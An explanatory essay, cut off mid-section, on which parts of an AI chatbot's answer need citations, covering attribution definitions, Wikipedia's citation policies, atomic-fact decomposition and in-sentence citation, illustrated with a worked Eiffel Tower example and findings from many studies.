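# Which parts of an AI answer need a source: information units, targeted attribution and when to cite

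## What does it mean for part of an answer to be grounded?

Many chat systems answer questions from documents retrieved by a search, and link parts of the answer to those documents so that readers can check them. Designers have to decide which parts need a source, because linking every sentence makes the answer hard to read, but a claim without a link is hard to check. In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Attributions in Long Document Comprehension via Coarse Grained Answer Decomposition*, Ramu, Goswami and colleagues (2024) observe that some parts of an answer need no source, and ask, "What exactly should be attributed?" Answering this question requires first explaining what it means for a document to support a piece of text, and how that differs from the text carrying a link.

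### From question to cited answer

The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program searches for documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question, and the model then writes an answer. The model also has parametric knowledge, which is the information it acquired in training. Developers commonly instruct it to rely only on the documents, but it can still draw on its parametric knowledge, and the text looks the same either way.

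According to Google's description of search with its Gemini models, an application sends the user's prompt with the search tool switched on. The model determines whether a search could improve the answer and, if so, writes and runs one or more queries. It then processes the results and composes a reply, which comes back with annotations. Each annotation contains a web address and two character positions that mark where the cited text begins and ends. In Google's sample reply about the 2024 European football championship, one annotation covers the sentence on Spain's win over England, and another, with a different web page, covers the sentence on Spain's record number of titles. An annotation in this format could also cover only part of a sentence, even just three words.

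How often AI models search before answering varies considerably. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers to mental health questions, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched in 50.3% of 380 requests and Google's gemini-3.5-flash returned search data in 88.2%. Perplexity's Sonar, which has no option to skip the search, searched every time. When gpt-5.4-mini didn't search, it still wrote a substantive answer, averaging over 1,300 characters, without citations.

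Even when a system searches for documents, it does not automatically cite them. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, points out that standard retrieval-augmented generation cannot refer back to its documents unless designers add a mechanism for it, which they do in two ways.

One approach is to have the model write citations along with the answer. Anthropic's *Citations*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes a current version. Software splits each document into sentences, the model writes citations in a fixed format as it answers, and the software converts these into quoted passages with their locations. In the sample reply, "the grass is green" has a citation, but the words before it, "According to the document," and the "and" after it do not. The model therefore chooses what to cite, and the wording of the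 prompt can affect that choice. Anthropic warns that a prompt demanding only JSON, a structured data format, may produce few citations or none.

The other way, post-hoc attribution, is to add citations after the answer is written. Ramu and colleagues define the task as taking a question, a finished answer and its source document, and finding the sentences in the document that support the attributable parts of the answer. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a commercial service of this kind. The service accepts any text, including text written by a person, along with up to 200 reference passages. In under half a second, it returns the passages that support each sentence.

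In some systems, even the search for a source happens after the answer is written. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) tested such post-hoc systems, in which the model answered from memory and a search then retrieved a passage to match. Human raters found that the passage supported the answer in 55.6% of cases for the best post-hoc system, against 65.5% for the best system that retrieved before answering. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of citing across four datasets, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and found more mixed results. On ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers, the most elaborate post-hoc method recovered 75% of the reference citations, while the most elaborate method of citing while writing recovered 37%. On FEVER, a collection of claims to verify, citing while writing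 scored 94% for correctness but recovered only 27% of the reference citations, while the post-hoc approach scored 75% for correctness and recovered 74%. I would not rely heavily on the FEVER comparison.

The paper's measure of correctness combines precision with recall, and the paper defines recall and coverage in almost the same words. Under those definitions, if coverage is 27%, correctness would have to be below 43%, so recall and coverage must differ in a way the definitions omit.

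### Supported, attributed, cited

Grounding means tying a part of an answer to evidence that supports it. Attribution means identifying the passage that supports it, whether or not the reader ever sees that passage. A citation is the marker the reader sees. Researchers use these terms loosely and often interchangeably, but attribution can be useful even when the reader sees no citation. For example, a developer can use it to remove unsupported sentences before anyone sees the answer.

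Google Cloud counts a claim as grounded only if the supplied passages wholly entail it. In its example, a sentence names Google's founders correctly but wrongly puts the founding in 1975, so the whole sentence counts as ungrounded.

A claim can have support but no citation. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), a user asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citation markers on the words "novel" and "the choice" but none on "three months", which is what the user asked for. Even if a retrieved document contains that figure, no citation leads the reader to it.

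The opposite failure, a citation that doesn't support its claim, is common in current systems. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations in the text, then fetched the cited pages. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Their method may be somewhat harsh, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the model never meant to cite. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) judged only the sentence that carried the citation and still found that 30.6% of 761,495 citations distorted their source, with rates from 12.3% to 44.9% across the ten models. Most citations were either fully supported or fully fabricated.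 The number of citations is therefore a poor measure of how well sources support an answer, a point that *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) also makes about chatbots' answers on the news.

A cited page can also support a statement without having been used to produce it. If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it, the model may have taken the fact from the page, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then picked a matching page. The reader sees the same text in both cases and can check it equally well. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. The displayed citations are also not a 
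full record of what the system consulted. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) draws on work by Strauss and colleagues that separates the pages a system apparently visited from those it cited.

### The "according to" test

For support itself, the standard definition comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, who named it Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A sentence passes if it meets four conditions:

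1. The system supplies, with the sentence, one or more parts of some body of documents. Call these parts P.
2. A reader can interpret the sentence in its context.
3. The sentence, rewritten to stand on its own, is a declarative statement.
4. A generic hearer would accept, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P," followed by the rewritten sentence, as of the time of the conversation.

The rewriting matters because sentences in a conversation depend on what came before. In the paper's running example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The reply, "he was 25 years old", could be about anyone. Its explicature, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but can be understood without the earlier conversation, adds Harrison's name and the album *Wonderwall Music*. The test applies to that paraphrase.

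The source for this reply gives Harrison's birth date in February 1943 and the album's release in November 1968, but not his age. Rashkin and colleagues still count the reply as attributable because the definition allows arithmetic and other reasoning from facts the source supplies. They concede that such cases are harder to judge. For example, adding up the running times of three films to get the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy also requires knowing which films make up the trilogy, and not every hearer knows that.

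The definition doesn't cover questions. If the system follows its reply with "Have you heard that album?", that sentence fails the third condition, and the paper leaves such sentences to future work. The test also doesn't check whether a statement is true. A sentence that accurately repeats a mistaken source passes, so anyone who cares about accuracy has to judge the source separately.

The generic hearer is an idealisation, so the researchers hired people to make the judgements. Five annotators judged each output, first deciding without seeing the source whether they could understand it, and then whether the source fully supported it. An output failed if any part of it was unsupported. Pairs of annotators agreed on support 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. They agreed less often with two of the paper's authors, who tended to be stricter about vague wording, such as when the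 answer named John Adams but the source had only "adams". As a sanity check, the researchers tested models that wrote their answers without seeing the document. Annotators found 22% to 25% of those models' interpretable answers attributable, compared with 87% to 88% for models that had seen it.

### Entailment models as a stand-in for the hearer

Having five annotators judge each answer costs too much for everyday development, let alone for a live chat, so researchers use an entailment model instead. A passage entails a statement if the passage, when true, makes the statement true. The model takes the passage as its premise and the statement, with enough context to interpret it, as its hypothesis. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the premise entails the hypothesis.

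Bohnet and colleagues scored attribution with an 11-billion-parameter language model trained on several collections of labelled entailment pairs. They gave it the question and answer together as the hypothesis, because an answer such as "230 million years ago" is unclear without its question, and they counted any score of 0.5 or more as attributable. The share of each system's answers that passed had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings. On individual questions the correlation was much lower and more variable, and they advised against reading much into single scores. When the entailment model chose which passage to show, human ratings were lower than the general trend would have predicted.

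That weakness matters for citing because each decision depends on a reliable judgement of a single sentence, which a good average across many sentences does not guarantee. Newer judges look better on single cases. Seo and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, for five classification tasks and compared its results with the majority view of three human annotators on 200 samples per dimension. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.88. Choosing the settings still requires some judgement. The Google Cloud service cites a passage only above a confidence threshold, 0.6 by default, and raising it gives fewer but stronger citations. The service also marks some sentences as needing no check, such as "Here is what I found."

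### The Eiffel Tower answer

An invented example brings these distinctions together. A user asks: "How tall is the Eiffel Tower, and how many storeys is that?" The search returns three passages:

- P1: "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall."
- P2: "From the ground to its tip, the Eiffel Tower measures 330 metres."
- P3: "Builders completed the Eiffel Tower in 1889."

The system replies with five sentences.

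| Label | Sentence | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | You asked how tall the Eiffel Tower is and how many storeys that makes. | none |
| S2 | The tower is 330 metres tall and was completed in 1889. | P1, P2, P3 |
| S3 | Paris is the capital of France. | none |
| S4 | At 3 metres a storey, this is about 110 storeys. | none |
| S5 | Would you like to know anything else about the tower? | none |

The "according to" test only partly sorts these sentences. It doesn't apply to S5, which is a question. S1 is a statement, but the evidence for it is the user's own message, not a retrieved passage. S3 is true but fails the test because none of the three passages mentions France. S4 follows from the height by a single division, but the system supplied the 3 metres, so a strict hearer might object to "according to P1". S2 passes when the three passages are taken together, though none of them supports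 the whole sentence on its own.

This test doesn't determine where citations belong. A sentence can pass it without needing a citation, or fail it and still leave a reader wanting one. Bohnet and colleagues, who worked with short answers that always needed a source, listed "deciding which statements need to be attributed" among the complications of moving to longer text. For the Eiffel Tower answer, we have to decide which of the five sentences should have a source and how many sources S2 should have.

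## Does every factual statement need a source?

The strictest rule comes from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an audit of four search engines that wrote cited answers. Under this rule, a system loses marks for any statement about the external world that its citations don't fully support, even if the statement seems obvious or trivially true. S3, the sentence about Paris being the capital of France, therefore needs a source, as does "The Pope is Catholic", the paper's own example.

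Their reasons are that generated statements may be wrong and that what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. They exempt statements the system makes about itself, such as that a language model cannot ban books, and questions to the user, such as an offer to say more. The rule covers almost everything else a search engine writes.

Huang and Chang (2023), in *Citation*, start instead from academic and professional practice. They propose that a model should cite any fact, idea or concept that isn't general knowledge. By this rule, "The Earth revolves around the Sun" can go without a citation, but the claim that the fastest-spinning stars can rotate more than 600 times a second should have one. They would usually exempt summaries and translations too, because these rework the input without adding anything new. An answer produced by retrieval-augmented generation is also a kind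 of summary, but the user hasn't read the retrieved documents, so the exemption only makes sense for text that the user supplied.

Huang and Chang admit that common knowledge is hard to define, and they don't define it. *LaMDA* (2022), an earlier paper on a Google chat model, used a working definition. It treated a claim as common knowledge if three crowdworkers all said they already knew it to be true, and such claims were not checked. This filter is loose. If 80% of people know a fact, three workers picked at random will all know it about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so roughly half of such facts would go unchecked even though one person in five doesn't know them.

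Other researchers have kept closer to the strict rule. In *HAGRID*, a dataset of cited answers (Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), every sentence is supposed to end with a reference, except generic ones such as "Below is an explanation." But the common-knowledge exemption is still in use. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) gives language models a list of reasons a sentence might need no citation, starting with "Common Knowledge."

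### Wikipedia's rule and the arguments over it

*Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) points out that few studies examine which content should be cited at all, and that most of those concern academic writing. Wikipedia's editors have far more practice with the question. Liu and colleagues took the word "verifiability" from them and describe Wikipedia's policy as requiring that the sources provided fully support each statement, but the policy requires less than that.

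Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that a reliable published source exist for everything in an article. It requires a citation in the text only for quotations, for material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and for contentious claims about living or recently deceased people. Wikipedia's no original research policy uses the same example as S3. It calls the statement that Paris is the capital of France "verifiable, even if not verified." The statement needs no citation because sources obviously exist and nobody is likely to object.

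Wikipedia's essay on material likely to be challenged sets the threshold at 50%, so an editor should cite a source if their experience suggests that someone is more likely than not to challenge the statement in good faith. Wikipedia's essay on when to cite sorts the cases by kind. Opinions, data and statistics should have citations. Facts that the average adult recognises as true don't need them, nor do facts that anyone familiar with the topic would recognise, such as that a computer's processor executes its instructions. An article on a novel needn't cite the novel for its plot, since readers can see where the plot comes from.

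Wikipedia editors disagree about whether obvious facts need a source. The Signpost's *Yes, the sky is blue* (2022) reprints an essay, begun in 2007 and written by 91 editors, that argues against demanding one. Its example is an editor who wanted a citation for the fact that most people have five digits on each hand. According to the essay, editors sometimes make such demands because they dislike the material. Wikipedia's page on citation underkill argues that the sky is not always blue, and that a source on the subject can tell readers more than the sentence does. This is a reasonable point, but it treats the citation as further reading rather than as a way to check the claim.

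Wikipedia's page on why most sentences should be cited raises a more practical problem. When a paragraph's only reference is at the end, a reader can't tell whether it covers the earlier sentences without searching the edit history. The editor who wrote the page proposed requiring a reference for every sentence, and the community rejected the proposal twice. Even that proposal exempted obvious facts, such as that the sky is blue, so the standard Liu and colleagues set for chatbots is stricter than the one Wikipedia rejected.

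### Three different tests

These rules mix three questions:

- Could the statement be false?
- Does a source for it exist?
- Does the reader need the source in order to trust the answer?

Liu and colleagues rely mainly on whether a statement could be false, and since any statement about the world could be, almost everything needs a citation by their standard. Wikipedia requires that a source exist for every statement, but the source must appear in the text only if the statement is likely to be challenged, which is a rough measure of readers' doubts. The common-knowledge exemption also depends mostly on what readers need.

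Whether a statement could be wrong, whether a source exists for it and whether the reader needs one are questions that often have different answers. A model could conceivably get the capital of France wrong, but sources for it are everywhere and hardly any reader needs one. An obscure casualty figure that a model recalls from its training could easily be false, and the reader can't judge it without a source, but there may be none to offer. No citation rule can fix this, so the system has to drop the figure or state that it has no source for it.

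University guides add another reason to cite sources, which is to give credit. Harvard's *The Exception*, a guide for students, defines common knowledge as what an educated reader generally knows. It allows a student to state without a citation that Franz Boas held the first academic appointment in anthropology in the United States, even though the student may never have heard this before. No particular person discovered the fact, so there is nobody to credit. This rule works against plagiarism, but it doesn't help a reader who has never heard of Boas and wonders whether the claim is true.

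Huang and Chang want citations both to credit authors and to help readers decide what to believe, but these purposes conflict in one of their suggestions. They suggest that a model could skip the citation when its output differs greatly from both its training data and the retrieved content. This makes sense for giving credit, because there is no author to credit. But it is almost the opposite of what readers need, since text that resembles nothing in the sources most needs checking.

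### Models make mistakes, but so do people

The first reason Liu and colleagues give, that generated statements may be wrong, is not enough by itself to reject the common-knowledge exemption. People make mistakes too, and Wikipedia, which strangers write, still allows the sentence about Paris to go uncited. The exemption depends on readers noticing errors. Nearly every adult knows the capital of France, so nearly every adult would notice if a writer put Lyon instead. The possibility of error matters only where the reader couldn't catch it, so the argument depends mostly on their second reason, that readers differ.

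There are still reasons to be more careful with a chatbot than with an encyclopedia. Wikipedia allows some statements to go unsourced, but any editor can challenge an uncited sentence, and whoever wants to keep it must then find a source. A chat answer usually has one reader and no later editors. That reader can ask for a source, but only after becoming suspicious.

Widely shared mistakes are a problem for both. Astronauts can't see the Great Wall of China from the Moon with the naked eye, but many people believe they can. Three crowdworkers might all report that they know this, and a filter like the one in *LaMDA* would then let the false claim through as common knowledge.

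Another argument against citing everything is that models make mistakes in their citations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations of numbered legal rules by 15 models. It found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% named a real rule that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% named a rule that doesn't exist. The best model, GPT-5.4, was right 90.3% of the time, and the worst was right 23.1% of the time.

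These rates are for legal rules cited by number, not links to retrieved passages, so they don't transfer directly to search-based systems. However, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools built on retrieval still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. It also cites a finding that the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

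Huang and Chang warn that a wrong citation can persuade users that someone has verified a claim when nobody has. A system that must cite a source for every sentence will sometimes attach a weak one to a statement that needed none, or that the system should have removed. The strict rule therefore depends on the system's ability to leave a sentence uncited, or delete it, when it finds no support.

### What a citation costs the reader

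Huang and Chang argue that too many citations overload readers and dilute the important ones. They also worry that a malicious user could follow extensive citations to collect sensitive information. Wikipedia's essay on citation overkill advises against more than three citations for a single point, because an article exists first of all to be read. Neither source measures these harms. Huang and Chang wrote a position paper, and the essay draws on editors' experience.

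Most of the complaints about clutter concern several citations on one claim, or the same citation repeated. The Signpost essay describes the first one or two citations for a point as informative and any more as argumentative. The American Psychological Association's 2020 manual, quoted in Coast Mountain College's *General Guidelines*, calls it overcitation to repeat a citation in every sentence while the source and topic stay the same. The manual advises citing the source in the first relevant sentence and omitting it from those that follow. A chat system could follow both the essay and the manual and still give every claim a source.

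When citations aren't repeated for every sentence they support, readers have to guess how far each one reaches. Under the manual's advice, a citation covers the sentences after it. But when Kamalloo and colleagues prepared answers for their annotators, they grouped an uncited sentence with the next cited one, since the citation might cover both. Someone who sees an uncited sentence between two cited ones can't tell which convention the system follows, or whether the sentence has a source at all.

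Does the cost in attention ever justify leaving a claim with no citation? A rough calculation helps. Let *p* be the chance that the statement is false, *q* the chance that the reader would follow the link and discover the error, *L* the loss this would prevent, and *a* the cost of the distraction. If catching errors is the only benefit, the citation is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *a*.

Suppose a marker takes a tenth of a second to read, one reader in 20 would follow it and catch the mistake, and the mistake would waste ten minutes. The citation then saves more time than it takes if the statement has more than about a 1 in 300 chance of being false. The chance is well below that for the sentence about Paris and above it for many figures in a chatbot's answer. If the loss is a thousand times larger, as it might be for a drug dose, the threshold falls to 1 in 300,000. These numbers are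 invented, but they illustrate why the decision should depend on the stakes as well as on how familiar the fact is. The common-knowledge exemption ignores stakes, though Wikipedia makes some allowance for them by requiring citations for contentious claims about living people.

Saving the reader's attention is also only a reason to hide a citation marker, not to skip checking the sentence. A developer can still check every sentence against the retrieved passages before the user sees the answer, and display only some of the results. Sentences without citations could then still have been checked, although the reader would have to take the developer's word for it.

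### Applying the rules without knowing the reader

Human writers usually have some idea of who their readers are. The College of DuPage tells students to ask who their audience is, what they can assume it knows, and whether reasonable people would want to confirm the claim. A Wikipedia editor writes for the public, but has seen which statements other editors challenge. A chat system often has no information about the user beyond the conversation so far.

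Wikipedia's 50% threshold is hard to apply to AI answers. Suppose a statement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of prompting a challenge from any one reader. If 1,000 people read the article and decide independently, the chance of at least one challenge is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%, so the editor should cite a source. In a chat with a single reader, the chance is 0.1%, so no source is needed under the same threshold. To match Wikipedia's level of protection, a developer would have to consider everyone who might receive that answer, and would end up citing almost as much as Liu and colleagues want.

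Their own rule doesn't depend on the reader, which is an advantage in an audit because annotators can apply it without knowing who asked the question or why. It suits an everyday product less well, because it treats a passing remark about Paris as needing a citation just as much as the figure the user asked for.

Harvard tells students to cite when they aren't sure whether they need to, since the worst that can happen is that an instructor tells them they didn't. This is good advice for a student who might otherwise be accused of plagiarism. But a chatbot has to make this choice many times in every answer, and if it cites whenever it is unsure whether the reader needs a source, it will cite nearly everything.

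The question gives the system one good piece of evidence about its reader. A person who asks for the capital of France probably doesn't know it, or wants to be sure. "Paris" is not common knowledge for that person, even if the average adult knows it, and a source would be useful. In the Eiffel Tower conversation, the same fact is an aside that nobody asked about. A fixed list of well-known facts would treat the two cases alike.

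### The Eiffel Tower answer under each rule

The table shows whether each sentence of the Eiffel Tower answer needs a source. Some of these verdicts are open to interpretation, because nobody wrote the rules for answers like this one.

| Sentence | Liu and colleagues | Huang and Chang | Wikipedia's verifiability policy | Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: restates the question | Probably not | No | No | No |
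| S2: height and completion date | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least for the height | Probably not |
| S3: Paris is the capital | Yes | No | No | No |
| S4: about 110 storeys | Yes | Unclear | Only for the 3 metres, if someone might challenge it | Probably not |
| S5: offers more help | No | No | No | No |

S1 and S5 are easy cases. Liu and colleagues don't mention sentences that repeat the user's question, but S1 describes the conversation, so it would be odd to look for a web page to support it.

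Under Harvard's rule, a student could probably state the facts in S2 without a citation, because the tower's height and completion date appear in many reference works and aren't one scholar's discovery. Yet the height is exactly what the user wanted to know, which is the clearest sign that a rule about credit is the wrong model for a chat system. The other rules require a source for S2, but not all three citations. P1 supports the height and P3 supports the date, while P2 only repeats P1.

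The rules conflict most clearly over S3. The statement is almost certainly true and sources for it exist, but none is among the three retrieved passages. The user didn't ask about it and is unlikely to doubt it. To follow Liu and colleagues' rule, the system would have to run another search for a fact that doesn't help answer the question, so deleting the sentence would be simpler.

S4 is harder because it combines a calculation with an assumption. Wikipedia's no original research policy permits routine calculations, such as converting units or working out someone's age, but forbids combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. Dividing 330 by 3 is routine, but the system supplied the 3 metres per storey, and that figure is doubtful. At 4 metres a storey, the answer would be about 83 storeys instead of 110. Citing P1 would therefore support the 330 metres, which is already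 secure, and leave the 3 metres without a source. The reader mainly needs to see the assumption, which S4 states, and might also want a source for the typical height of a storey.

Even S2 needs more than one answer if we decide by what the reader needs. The user asked for the tower's height and would want a source for it, but didn't ask when the tower was finished, so the date may not need one. A single yes or no for the whole sentence can't show this difference.

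## How large should the unit that gets a source be?

In their audit of search engines, Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one statement and assigned it every citation it contained. They acknowledged that this is awkward, giving the example "Cups can be made of glass or plastic," with one citation after "glass" and another after "plastic". A reader could check the sentence's two claims separately. If both citations came at the end, the reader couldn't tell whether each source covers glass, plastic or both.

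S2 in the Eiffel Tower answer has the same problem. It gives a height and a date, followed by three citations, so a reader checking the date may first open two pages about the height. Judging the sentence as a whole is also crude, because one wrong year would make the whole sentence count as unsupported, as in Google Cloud's example about its founders.

### From summary content units to atomic facts

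Smaller units came from research on summaries. People write different but equally good summaries of the same documents. To score summaries by content despite this variation, Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), compared several human summaries and marked the pieces of meaning that recurred, which they called summary content units. A unit is no bigger than a clause, and its weight is the number of summaries that express it.

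In their example, four summaries report that two Libyans were accused of the Lockerbie bombing, and three of them date the indictment to 1991. The accusation is therefore a unit of weight four and the date is a unit of weight three. Annotators divided the rest of the four sentences into nine other units. They drew the boundaries by comparing what different writers had included, so they didn't have to decide in the abstract how small a unit should be.

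*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to single answers. It defines an atomic fact as "a short sentence conveying one piece of information". A language model splits each sentence of an answer into these facts, and the score is the share of them that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports. Every fact counts equally. Biographies written by ChatGPT at the time averaged about 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

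S2 splits into two atomic facts:

- "The tower is 330 metres tall." P1 and P2 each support this in full.
- "The tower was completed in 1889." P3 supports this in full.

Each fact now has at least one passage that is enough by itself.

### What goes wrong as units shrink

S2 is an easy case because it has one obvious place to divide. "One piece of information" doesn't specify where to stop dividing. In an example from Min and colleagues, a sentence names three television shows in which Ylona Garcia has appeared, and the split produces eight facts. Three begin with "She", so nobody could check them without the rest of the answer. Another three state only that each show is a TV show. The fact that Garcia "has appeared in various TV shows" adds nothing to the facts about her three appearances. A system that cited every unit would put eight citations on this sentence, several of them for trivial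 or redundant facts.

The annotators who corrected these splits merged facts in 34% of cases and divided them further in 18%. InstructGPT, which made the splits, therefore seems to have divided the text too finely more often than too coarsely.

Splitting can also remove words that a claim needs to be true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If a system shortens this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", a source that includes the overseas departments will appear to contradict it, although the original sentence was correct. But if everything stays in one unit, a wrong year makes the whole claim fail.

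Their solution is to keep a core claim and attach each qualifier to it separately, so that a checker can reject the year and accept the rest. They also count repeated information once. For example, splitting a sentence about the two competitions Ronaldo won at Corinthians produced four units from three pieces of information, because the fact that he played for the club appeared twice. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, their scores differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This was a small gain over two rival methods, which differed by 0.085 to 0.10.

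Fixed templates make fragmentation worse. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) compared atomic facts with a scheme that forces every claim into six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how). A short claim rarely has six parts, and the scheme produced fragments too vague to check. Atomic splitting avoided the worst of this problem because it makes only as many units as the claim contains. But *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) reports Huang's argument that splits made by language models are unstable and unreliable. If so, the same sentence could receive different citations on different runs.

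### Rewriting units to stand alone

The usual fix is to rewrite each unit so that it stands on its own, as the "according to" test requires. The system replaces pronouns with names and restores any date, place or condition that the split removed. For example, "The tower was completed in 1889" becomes "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889." Nenkova and Passonneau had already done this by hand. For a unit that appeared in the summaries only as "in 1991", they wrote a label explaining that this was when the indictment took place.

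Rewriting works best as a separate step before splitting. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared models' splits of 635 sentences with atomic facts that people had written for them. Models scored lower when they skipped the rewriting, and they did worse when asked to rewrite silently while splitting than when they rewrote in a separate step. In the best method, Gemini 3 Pro rewrote the text first and then split it one sentence at a time. This method reached an F1 of 81.8 out of 100; F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high.

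Rewriting a unit risks adding claims. Suppose a model rewrites the second half of S2 as "The Eiffel Tower, which Gustave Eiffel's company built in Paris, was completed in 1889." P3 supports the date but not the company or the city, so the unit fails because of words that weren't in the answer. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) therefore propose that a unit should stand alone and contain as little extra information as possible.

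These two aims conflict in practice. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested their method against VeriScore, which keeps qualifiers inside full sentences, on long answers about varied topics. According to a model judge, 98.0% of VeriScore's units stood alone, compared with 95.4% of theirs. But only 97.0% of VeriScore's units followed from the original text, compared with 98.5% of theirs. That left about 300 of VeriScore's 10,686 units that didn't follow from the text. When the researchers read some of VeriScore's output, they found that it sometimes added information the text didn't contain.

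### Does splitting make checking more accurate?

Earlier studies, as summarised in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), found that the way a system splits claims affects the verdicts but does not consistently improve them across text lengths and checking models.

A strong model can check short claims better without splitting them. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested this on claims that came with their evidence. With their main model, Qwen3.5-397B, checking whole claims scored an F1 of 86.2, their own splitting method 85.9, and two other splitting methods 83.6 and 81.1. With a smaller model, the gap between whole claims and their method grew to about four points. The test favoured whole claims, because it required no search for evidence, and smaller units might make better search queries.

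One reason is that every extra unit gives the checker another chance to reject a good claim. If a checker correctly accepts each supported unit 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will accept all four parts of a true claim only 89% of the time (0.97<sup>4</sup>). Leaving a claim with several parts whole risks the opposite error, accepting it on evidence for only some of them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found cases in which a model did this. A checker could make the same mistake with S2 if it saw only P1.

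Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, looked for the conditions under which splitting helps. They took 399 complex claims from Twitter rumours about breaking news, split them into 1,169 parts, and had annotators mark the evidence for each part and judge whether it was true. A model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the whole claims:

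| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| The parts, all the evidence repeated for each, and the annotators' verdicts | 0.587 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence and the annotators' verdict | 0.627 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence but no verdict | 0.549 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence and a verdict predicted by the model | 0.596 |

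The best result overstates the benefit of splitting, because the model had already received a correct verdict on every part. Without those verdicts, splitting with matched evidence did slightly worse than not splitting. On another dataset, where the researchers repeated all the evidence and supplied no verdicts, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

This suggests that a citing system gains little by splitting S2 into two facts if it then attaches all three passages to both. It has to match P3 to the date and P1 to the height. However, these studies measure the accuracy of verdicts, not how easily readers can check an answer. Readers might still benefit from seeing which source supports which fact, even if the split doesn't help the automatic checker.

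All these methods divide a sentence by its content. A system could also divide it by what the user asked, or let readers select the words they want a source for.

### Citations inside a sentence

Another option is to put the markers inside the sentence, where their positions show which source belongs to which claim. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ALiiCE*, designed a way to evaluate such citations, which works as follows on the sentence about cups:

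1. Software removes the markers and draws a dependency tree, a diagram of which words in the sentence depend on which.
2. It attaches each marker to the nearest word, preferably the one before it. Here these are "glass" and "plastic".
3. For each marker, it finds where that word's branch of the tree meets the other marker's branch, and removes or replaces the material that belongs to the other marker.
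4. It turns the remaining words back into text, which gives "Cups can be made of glass" and "Cups can be made of plastic".

An entailment model then tests each claim against its own citations only. If one source supports both claims in a sentence and another supports only the second, a test of the whole sentence counts the second source as unnecessary, even though it is a good citation for the second claim. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 answers with citations inside sentences had a precision of 67.2% under a sentence-level test and 74.2% under ALiiCE. Recall fell from 80.4% to 75.4% because each claim needed support from its own citations.

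The parser sometimes makes mistakes, as when it turned part of a sentence about signs of fetal death into "include gas Deuel's halo sign", where "gas" belonged to a different claim. But when the researchers had GPT-3.5 correct the extracted claims, the entailment verdict changed for only 37 of 5,858. A more basic limit is that the method needs markers in different places. If all three citations are at the end of S2, it cannot separate the height from the date.

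Models in 2024 seldom put citations inside sentences. In one GPT-3.5 set-up, only 8% of answers had them. Newer systems can do it, as in Anthropic's sample reply about the grass. Human raters did not always find these citations useful, even when they were correct. The citations helped most when the claims had a clear logical relation, such as a parallel, a cause or a contrast. The two halves of S2 are parallel, so a marker after each would probably help.

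### How long should the source passage be?

The size of the cited passage also matters. Many benchmarks have models cite single sentences or short spans because a reader can check these quickly. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this, using 585 English queries and four open models. The models had 8 to 120 billion parameters, and two came from Meta's Llama family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

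Each query came with its complete source document, divided into numbered passages of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The model wrote an answer and cited passages by number. For a given query, only the passage boundaries changed.

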